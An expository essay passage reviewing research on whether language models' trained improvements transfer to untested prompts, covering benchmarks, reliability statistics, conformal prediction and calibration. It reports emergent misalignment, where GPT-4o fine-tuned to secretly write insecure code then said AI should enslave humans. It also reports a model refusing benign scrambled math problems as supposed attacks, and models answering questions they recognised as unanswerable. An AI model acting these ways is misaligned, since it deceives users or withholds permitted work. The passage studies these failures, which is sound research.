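With the repaired rubrics, the model gained 14.2 points in medicine and 6.6 in finance and law, so a little under half of the improvement carried over, though points on different tests aren't strictly comparable. This is strong evidence against the idea that all corrections are patches, but a score of 25.5 in finance and law is still low. The model could search the web during these tests, so it may have become better at finding and using information without knowing any more law.

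Improvement can also carry over from general tasks to professional ones. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three models with rubrics for ordinary chatbot conversations, and all three improved on the hard part of HealthBench.

Feedback on how to follow complicated instructions also seems to carry over well. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. Most of the prompts involved business writing, scheduling and similar work. After training, the model met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts of the same kind, up from 57.9%. Its scores on two tests by other teams rose from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%.

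The model improved most at remembering instructions during a conversation, where its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, even though every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of 20 requirements in one message takes the same skill as keeping track of requirements that build up over many messages. If they are right, feedback on single-message prompts can help with some of the long conversations that experts never grade.

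They also report that GLM 4.6, a much larger model, improved after practising customer support in a simulated company. Its success rate on unfamiliar tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells expert data. Their result on following instructions comes from a single training run. *Autorubric* (2026) tried a similar experiment with 402 prompts, keeping a fifth for testing. Its model improved slightly on an outside test, but the improvement could easily have been chance (p = 0.28).

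Knowledge of what to check in a particular field carries over less reliably. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) gave models general-purpose rubrics as examples, then had them write rubrics for health questions. The models scored about 19 out of 100 for agreement with physicians' rubrics without the examples, and 18 or 19 with them. The researchers think physicians apply more specific standards than the examples contained. *EvoLM* (2026) had more success by training a model to write rubrics for general tasks. The model's health rubrics matched experts' rubrics better than GPT-4.1's did. Training may have taught the model a general method that a few examples could not.

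### When narrow training spreads too far

Betley and colleagues (2025) found a much more worrying kind of transfer, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its replies to a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

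The flawed code alone can't explain this, because the model did not become harmful in the same way when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model that did become harmful seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and to have behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

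Training on a few thousand examples of one narrow coding task changed answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, whereas a patch would have changed only the coding. But this broad effect gives users no reason to trust a model on unanticipated prompts. A laboratory that tested only the code after such training would miss the most dangerous changes.

Ordinary training in one field can also do some harm to performance in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems in either mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training in other fields hurt performance in mathematics and science more than it hurt performance in logic and puzzles.

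### What tends to carry over

| What the training taught | New prompts in the test | How well it carried over |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated fact | The same fact in reverse | Hardly at all with standard training |
| A fact within a connected body of knowledge | The same fact in reverse | Partly |
| When to say "I don't know" | Unfamiliar questions of the same kind | Well |
| How to follow many instructions | Other tests and longer conversations | Fairly well, in one study |
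| How to answer medical questions well | Finance and law | A little under half the gain, in one study |
| Writing insecure code without telling the user | Unrelated subjects | Widely, and harmfully |

Step 3 of the critics' argument, that a correction fixes little beyond the cases it covers, is therefore roughly right about isolated facts and wrong about many habits and procedures. But the two conclusions rest on different experiments. The studies of facts mostly used supervised fine-tuning or editing on models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the studies of professional habits used reinforcement learning on small models, which had more room to improve than the best commercial models do. None of these studies compared how far training on facts and training on habits carried in the same current model.

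Many expert corrections teach both a fact and a habit. A pharmacist who corrects the warfarin answer teaches the model a fact about ibuprofen and the habit of checking what else a patient takes. For naproxen, the habit may be enough, because the model's training data probably already covers its interaction with warfarin. For a drug approved last month, the model might check what else the patient takes but still fail to identify which medicines are dangerous to combine with it.

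## Altered and new questions put to finished models

Outsiders cannot run training experiments on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they don't control the training data and can't see most of it. But they can take a question that a model has probably seen and change it so that the remembered answer is wrong. They can also ask a question that nobody could answer when the model was trained. Many models, especially older and smaller ones, have answered altered questions incorrectly. Yet in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that no expert had been able to solve, so no trainer could have supplied the answers.

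### One question, before and after

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, altered problems from American mathematics competitions. One of them, slightly reworded here, is about ten people at a round table:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A host picks three of the ten at random. What is the chance that they sit in consecutive seats? | The host picks three at random to speak in a set order. What is the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third? |
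| Possible picks | 120 | 720 |
| Picks that fit | 10 | 20 |
| Answer | 1/12 | 1/36 |

In the altered version, the second speaker must sit in the middle, so each row of three neighbors allows only two of its six possible orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, 1/12, accounts for the three sitting together but not for their order.

That looks like a remembered answer, but one reply is weak evidence. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times, the model answered correctly ten times, and only three of the ten mistakes were of this kind. Someone who had never seen the original could also overlook the order.

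Memorization is still a concern with popular tests. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked for signs that small open models had memorized GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Falcon3-3B had a contamination score of 78.1%, compared with 1.3% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B. After a minimal change to the text, every model's contamination score was zero.

### Changed numbers and useless facts

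*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this type, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers, and put the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Another version added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and got 185.

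| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With a useless clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the best models even in 2024. The researchers concede that the resulting drops in score are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. But the drops from adding a useless clause are much too large to be chance.

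Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets of questions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. The paper reports a standard deviation of 3 points for Gemma, which is no more than one would expect by chance, because a model with a 79% chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of up to about 4 points on sets of 100 questions. The variation still shows that Gemma was not applying a method reliably, because every version of a problem needed the same steps and the software always chose the most probable token.

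### When the old method stops working

A new number usually leaves the method of solution intact. With 12 people at the round table, for example, the original method gives 12/220. Huang and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the old method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a popular collection. The simple version could be solved in the same way as the original, while the hard version looked similar but needed a different approach. The researchers tested 18 models, including these:

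| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath, a small model specialized in mathematics, is an example of a patch. The MATH benchmark has separate questions for training and testing. MetaMath got 32% of the training questions right but only 5% of the test questions, and a simple change to the training questions lowered its score on them to 7%. By contrast, o1-mini scored 94% on the training questions and 93% after the simple change, so it had learned much more from such problems than their answers.

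The hard changes lowered every model's score. o1-mini lost 16 percentage points and GPT-4o lost 28, but o1-mini's error rate nearly quadrupled, from 5.7% to 21.5%, while GPT-4o's nearly doubled. Someone who judged o1-mini by its score on the familiar questions would have badly underestimated its error rate on the altered ones.

Memorization accounts for only part of this. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on hard versions of problems that the model could solve in an easier form. They blamed memorization for about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In these cases the model usually ignored a changed condition or used a familiar technique without checking that it still applied. It rarely recited an old answer. One altered problem asked for only the smallest solution, while the original had asked for all of them. In 5 of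 20 attempts, o1-mini still gave all of them.

The researchers also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple version. On the hard version it fixed some mistakes but caused others, so most models gained less than five points. An expert's worked example could mislead a model in the same way if the user's case differs in an important detail.

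### Taking away the right option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler change to multiple-choice questions from a medical exam, replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". They started with 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
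|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did much better than the others. But with only 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise. DeepSeek-R1's true drop could plausibly be between 3 and 19 points.

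Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medical content is the same. I doubt this is quite true of the exam, since the correct option is itself a useful clue.

Suppose a student knows the answer to 60% of the questions and can narrow the rest down to two options, one of them right. The student will score about 80% on the original exam. If the right option is removed, the student will tend to pick the other plausible one and score only 60%. This 20-point drop doesn't involve any memory of the exam, but it does show that a multiple-choice score can overstate how well someone would do without a list of options. Patients and doctors normally ask questions without one.

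### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the medical test on the models of late 2026, but several studies from this year have tested newer models on similarly altered questions. The results depend on what the researchers changed.

Strange formatting now does little harm to some of the best models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, a difficult high school math competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each change. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two of the open-weight models. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attack. If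 so, training meant for one kind of prompt hurt performance on another that nobody had anticipated. The test can't rule out that models had memorized the answers, because the scrambling didn't change them.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the answers by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, such as the one on the Apollo program, with invented ones. They then asked nine models the same 12 questions about both versions of each text. Where the answer depended on the replaced details, all nine models reasoned significantly worse about the invented version. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points.

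But the models rarely gave the answer that was true of the real article. GPT-OSS-20B also lost as much on questions that only required finding a stated fact as on questions that required reasoning (7.0 points each). Models seem to handle a text better in general when the material is familiar, which is a different weakness from reciting stored answers.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors still lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy in thinking mode by an average of 14.7 points, with the largest drop in grade-school mathematics. The language of the question also matters. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) altered grade-school problems in Bangla and found gaps of 20 to 40 points when open models answered without being told to reason step by step, and smaller gaps when they reasoned first.

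Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 new tests from the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The four models tested were fairly old, but the stronger ones handled rewording well and usually noticed when a question left out essential information. All four did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, which might have someone give away more apples than they own. The models calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

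The best models are no longer much affected by changes to names, numbers and layout. They have improved less on unfamiliar content, damaged text and false premises, although much of the evidence for this comes from models well behind the current leaders.

### Harder questions and human slips

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret if the altered question is simply more difficult. The hard versions in MATH-Perturb were meant to require more advanced skills, so even a perfect reasoner with limited time might do worse on them. The simple versions are a fairer test of memorization, and the strongest models lost almost no accuracy on them.

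Some altered questions are also unclear. One problem in GSM-Symbolic asks how much more ten loaves at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer is $60, which ignores the donation. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A reasonable person might do the same, because the word "if" suggests that the donation matters. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found problems on which three ways of using a model failed identically, and recommends having people try them to check whether the model or the question is at fault.

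People make similar mistakes. Many will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. None of the studies above gave its altered questions to a comparable group of people, so they can't show that models make such mistakes more often than people do. That comparison matters more for deciding whom to consult than for assessing the critics' claim about models, since a model that misses a changed detail is unreliable whether or not people miss it too.

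### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem avoids most of these difficulties. Its answer can't be in the training data, and no expert can have supplied it when correcting the model's earlier attempts. Newly written competition problems come close. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts. But a competition problem has a known solution and often resembles older problems.

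In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, but mathematicians had struggled for decades to find how the maximum grows as points are added.

On November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One concerns linear programming, which finds the best choice under a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. Fast methods already existed, but their speed guarantees depended on how many digits the numbers had. The new algorithm is also efficient, and its number of arithmetic steps depends only on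 how many variables and limits there are.

The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints in a linear program define a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. On a cube, which has six sides in three dimensions, any two corners are at most three edges apart. The conjecture was that for every such shape, the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The AI's disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

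These results refute the strong version of the critics' argument, that models succeed only where someone has corrected them. Using training material to settle a question that its authors could not settle is transfer, even though the pre-training text contained centuries of mathematics and experts may well have taught the models a great deal about writing proofs. It is also very different from Smith's picture of a model that needs separate training for each choice between two loans.

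### How far the mathematical results reach

A model's success on open problems does not show how often it succeeds. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a program can recognize a valid proof. In 500 attempts, the model will find at least one valid proof 99.3% of the time, and the company can discard the rest. A client who asks the same model for legal advice has no such program and sees only one attempt. At the same success rate, the advice would be bad 99% of the time. The unit distance result took only one attempt, so not every success depends on discarding failed attempts. Still, a list of solved problems leaves out those the models tried and failed to solve.

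Mathematics also suits verifiable rewards, and Kruer already considers it the best case for language models. The 2026 results cast doubt on his idea of a "small neighborhood" around the training tasks, since a neighborhood that includes problems open for decades is not small in the ordinary sense. It may still be confined to mathematics and similar fields.

Theorems also differ from most practical questions because they come with everything needed to settle them. Reasoning alone can't reveal Adam Kalai's birthday, and a doctor often has to work out which facts are missing. Technology Networks describes a 2026 study that tested 21 models on clinical cases. Mass General Brigham identifies it as work by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. Given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. The models did consistently worse at earlier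 steps, such as listing the possible diagnoses and deciding how to test them.

### Why one system can do both

AI settled the Hirsch conjecture in the same year that typing errors in grade-school problems led GPT-5.4 to make mistakes. This seems strange, but part of the explanation is that these were different models, with different amounts of time to reason. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed accepted that failures of smaller open models may not apply to the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further, saying that one prominent set of negative results from Apple is simply wrong about modern models.

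Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the models mostly do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed so many examples of mathematical steps that it can combine them in new ways, and a checker or a mathematician can then verify the result. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct written reasoning with irrelevant text did not hurt its performance on one formal task. If that result is typical, a model's convincing explanation is weak evidence that its answer is right.

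The strong reading fails even if Kambhampati is correct, because a model that proves a famous theorem by combining steps in a new way has still produced a proof that nobody supplied. His account would also help explain the failures on easy problems, since combining familiar steps works well when a checker rejects the bad combinations and less well when a user has to accept the first one.

Familiarity may matter too. When a well-known puzzle is altered, a model can still give the usual answer, as happened with some versions of Monty Hall. An open problem has no established answer to repeat, so the model may avoid this error even when the problem is harder for people.

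The difficulty of a question is a fairly good guide to whether a human expert will answer it correctly. Someone who can prove a deep theorem about polyhedra can almost certainly count Oliver's kiwis. People who judge a language model the same way may check its answers to hard questions but trust its answers to easy ones, where a changed detail or a false premise can still cause errors.

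## What testing can show about prompts nobody tested

Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot 3,000 questions about adult doses, and pharmacists find no mistakes in its answers. The hospital now has good evidence that the chatbot is reliable on adult doses, but much weaker evidence about children's doses. A claim about reliability therefore needs to state a range of prompts, and a model's reliability is the chance that it gives an acceptable answer to a prompt from that range. Trust is warranted when people rely on the model in proportion to their evidence about the range. Relying on the chatbot for children's doses would be unwarranted even if its answers were right, and ignoring it on adult doses would disregard good evidence.

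Engineers learned to think this way about ordinary software decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody could use test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another.

A test score alone can't establish how a model will answer untested prompts. Two models could both answer all 3,000 test prompts correctly, even if one were right about everything else and the other wrong about everything else. Real models are less extreme because training on one prompt affects answers to others. A good score is therefore some evidence about similar prompts, but its strength depends on how well training transfers to them, which the score doesn't measure.

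Even a change in working conditions can alter a score. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points when the folder contained irrelevant documents as well as the necessary ones. GPT-5.6-sol tied for last place with only the necessary documents (82.9%) but came second when the irrelevant ones were included (78.9%). The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions, and Sánchez found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded answers.

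### The rule of three

Testing has limits even within the tested range. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a perfect result would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
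|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in a million |

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The rule assumes that testers draw the prompts at random from the range they care about and that the tests are independent. Thirty questions, each reworded 100 times, make 3,000 prompts, but they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

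OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT for clinicians shows why it matters whether test conversations are a random sample of real use. Physicians found about 28 unsatisfactory replies in 6,924 conversations. If those conversations were a random sample of clinical use, the true rate of unsatisfactory replies would probably be between 0.27% and 0.58%. But clinicians chose what to try, so that interval applies only to the kinds of conversation they thought of.

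### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation regulators have asked that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, the tester would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

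*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached a similar conclusion. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves a system less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that had been tested for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure by its 40th failure, and for 70 times by its 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Expert feedback probably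 has similarly diminishing returns, because experts see a model's common mistakes before its rare ones.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. Correcting a language model's answer about warfarin can likewise make its answer about something else worse, and each update strictly speaking produces a new, untested model.

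But the aircraft results are too pessimistic for language models, for two reasons. One is that a company can run millions of prompts at once, while a flight computer usually has to run in real time. The difficulty then becomes grading the answers. If a pharmacist needed five minutes for each answer, three million answers would take 250,000 hours and cost $21.5 million at Mercor's average rate of $86 an hour.

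Another model could grade the answers for much less money than human experts, but it might share the tested model's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise noticed that cheap computing had made very long tests of ordinary software feasible, so the main doubt became whether the software checking the results could be trusted.

The other reason is that few people need a chatbot to be as reliable as a flight computer. A clinic that could accept one serious error in 1,000 answers would need about 3,000 well-graded tests without a failure, which is affordable. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people often cited them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget.

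### When rare prompts cause most of the errors

The average error rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 95% of the prompts a model receives are familiar and it gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other 5% are unanticipated, and it gets 20% of those wrong. (All these figures are invented.)

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95,000 | 0.5% | 475 |
| Unanticipated | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
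| All | 100,000 | 1.475% | 1,475 |

The true error rate is about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the errors come from the rare prompts. A company that tested only familiar prompts would report 0.5%. More tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.5%.

The company might know that 5% of prompts are unanticipated but not how often the model gets them wrong. It could then say only that the overall error rate is between 0.475% and 5.475%. To narrow this range, it has to test some of the unanticipated prompts. By the rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row would support an error rate below 1% on them. A random sample would need about 6,000 prompts to include 300 unanticipated ones. Even then, the result would be an average over all the rare kinds of prompt, and the model might still fail badly on one kind.

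### Sampling from real use

A company can test prompts that nobody anticipated by drawing prompts at random from its records and having experts grade the answers. In the invented example, a sample of 3,000 prompts would include about 150 unanticipated ones, and the experts would find about 44 errors across the whole sample. The estimated overall error rate would be about 1.5%, accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

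Trainers cannot anticipate every blunder, as Smith says, but they can estimate how common the blunders are. This estimate, like the Good–Turing estimate, is reliable only while future prompts resemble past ones. The company also has no records until it releases the model to someone. A small trial release limits the harm, but its participants may ask different questions than later users do.

Before release, a developer could leave several whole kinds of prompt out of post-training, then test the model on them. The gap between its performance on those prompts and on others would show roughly how much worse it does on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. That estimate would hold for prompts users invent later only if they are about as unfamiliar as the ones the developer left out.

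### Forecasting rare failures

A perfect test result can hide small risks, because a model may answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model will produce a particular kind of bad reply. They then look at how this probability rises among the worst prompts and extend the trend to forecast the risk across a much larger number of prompts.

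An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the worst prompt in a typical set of 100 produces a bad reply 0.1% of the time, and the worst in a set of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the logarithm shrank by a third when the number of prompts grew tenfold. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion:

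| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.05 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten worst prompts in the test. Their method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

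In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

A factor of ten is a wide margin: a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast could still warn a company about a failure that had not yet appeared. The experiments concerned harmful behavior in 2024 models and did not test factual mistakes, which may follow a different pattern. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts came from the same distribution, so their forecasts apply when people ask more questions of the same sort. They left other kinds of questions to future research.

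### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's output without using any knowledge of how the model works. *Differentiable Conformal Training* describes a version for written answers. Software divides an answer into claims, gives each claim a risk score, and deletes every claim that scores above a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier answers that someone has checked.

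Suppose a pharmacist has checked 99 answers and the company wants at least 90% of its edited answers to contain no false claims. For each checked answer, the company finds the false claim with the lowest risk score, since this is the one most likely to slip through. It ranks the 99 scores and sets the threshold just below the tenth lowest. If the next prompt is of the same sort as the others, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has only a 10% chance of landing among the lowest ten, where a false claim could survive. In general, for n checked answers and a permitted error rate of α, the guarantee for standard conformal prediction is

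1 − α ≤ P(success) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit requires that no scores are tied. The lower limit holds even if the risk scores are poor, but the software then deletes many true claims. In the worst case it deletes every claim, and the model has in effect abstained.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new prompts would make no statistical difference. An unanticipated prompt may well violate it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) states the guarantee only under exchangeability.

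Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard method uses one threshold for every prompt. If unanticipated prompts made up 5% of the total, a system could meet the 90% target by succeeding on 94% of the familiar prompts and only 14% of the unanticipated ones.

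The guarantee also depends on correctly identifying the false claims in the checked answers. According to *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a model may do this by comparing each claim with a reference text. If that model makes mistakes, the 90% figure refers to its judgments rather than to whether the claims are true.

### Whether a model's confidence is a useful warning

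A high error rate on unanticipated prompts would matter less if the model reliably reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. When a well-calibrated model reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy, and it doesn't guarantee a useful warning. A model that is right on 70% of all questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to check.

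A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it gives to its words, how sure it says it is when asked, or behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). These can conflict, and ordinary users see only the text.

OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training is still the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

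In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on models with public weights, testing six base models and their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. In the usual chat format, post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 22 percentage points. The gap grew by only 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B, but by 36 points for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

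The researchers also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating therefore reduced overconfidence without retraining.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives another sign of whether its answer is correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 70% of a base model's answers named Paris, they took its confidence in Paris to be 70%. Base models were well calibrated by this measure. Calibration was unreliable after post-training with reinforcement learning and when the models reasoned step by step. Consistent answers from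 a commercial chatbot are therefore weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

### Calibration on one task and another

Some recent commercial models do much better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models whether portraits were real and how confident they were in their answers. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident.

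But GPT-5.6-sol's good calibration did not extend to every task. Sánchez also tested it on reading charts, where it was nearly calibrated, and on the financial documents, where it was very overconfident:

| Task given to GPT-5.6-sol | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 points |
| Reading charts | +0.8 points |
| Answering questions about financial documents | About +16 points |

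On the documents, the model's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 82%. Someone who had checked its calibration only on portraits or charts would have trusted it far too much. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration is always relative to a particular distribution of questions. Like a high accuracy score, good calibration on tested prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's confidence will usefully warn of errors on others.

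Models are better at recognizing questions that nobody could answer without special access. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, mid-2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the best models usually gave 25%, the right figure for a blind guess among four options, and were correct somewhat more often.

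ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result. A wrong answer at 90% confidence costs 0.81, a wrong answer at 25% costs about 0.06, and a right answer at 90% costs 0.01. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an average of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing.

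Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Even this model was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, but it was severely overconfident on questions that required imagining moving objects or recalling a particular word from a book. An unanticipated prompt is more dangerous if it looks like an ordinary question, because it may contain no obvious cue for the model to lower its confidence.

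### Whether models abstain when they should

A model could express doubt by abstaining, but accuracy and abstention don't always improve together. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions with missing information, false assumptions or no agreed answer, and even the leading models of the time struggled. Training models to reason raised their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. On questions about events after their training data ended, more accurate models tended to abstain less appropriately. A carefully written system prompt helped models abstain.

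*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could often detect that a question had no answer, yet answered it anyway. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that detection doesn't reliably lead models to abstain. The paper's two-stage method improved abstention without harming the models' reasoning. This is encouraging because it may be easier to train a model to abstain when it detects an unanswerable question than to train it to detect one.

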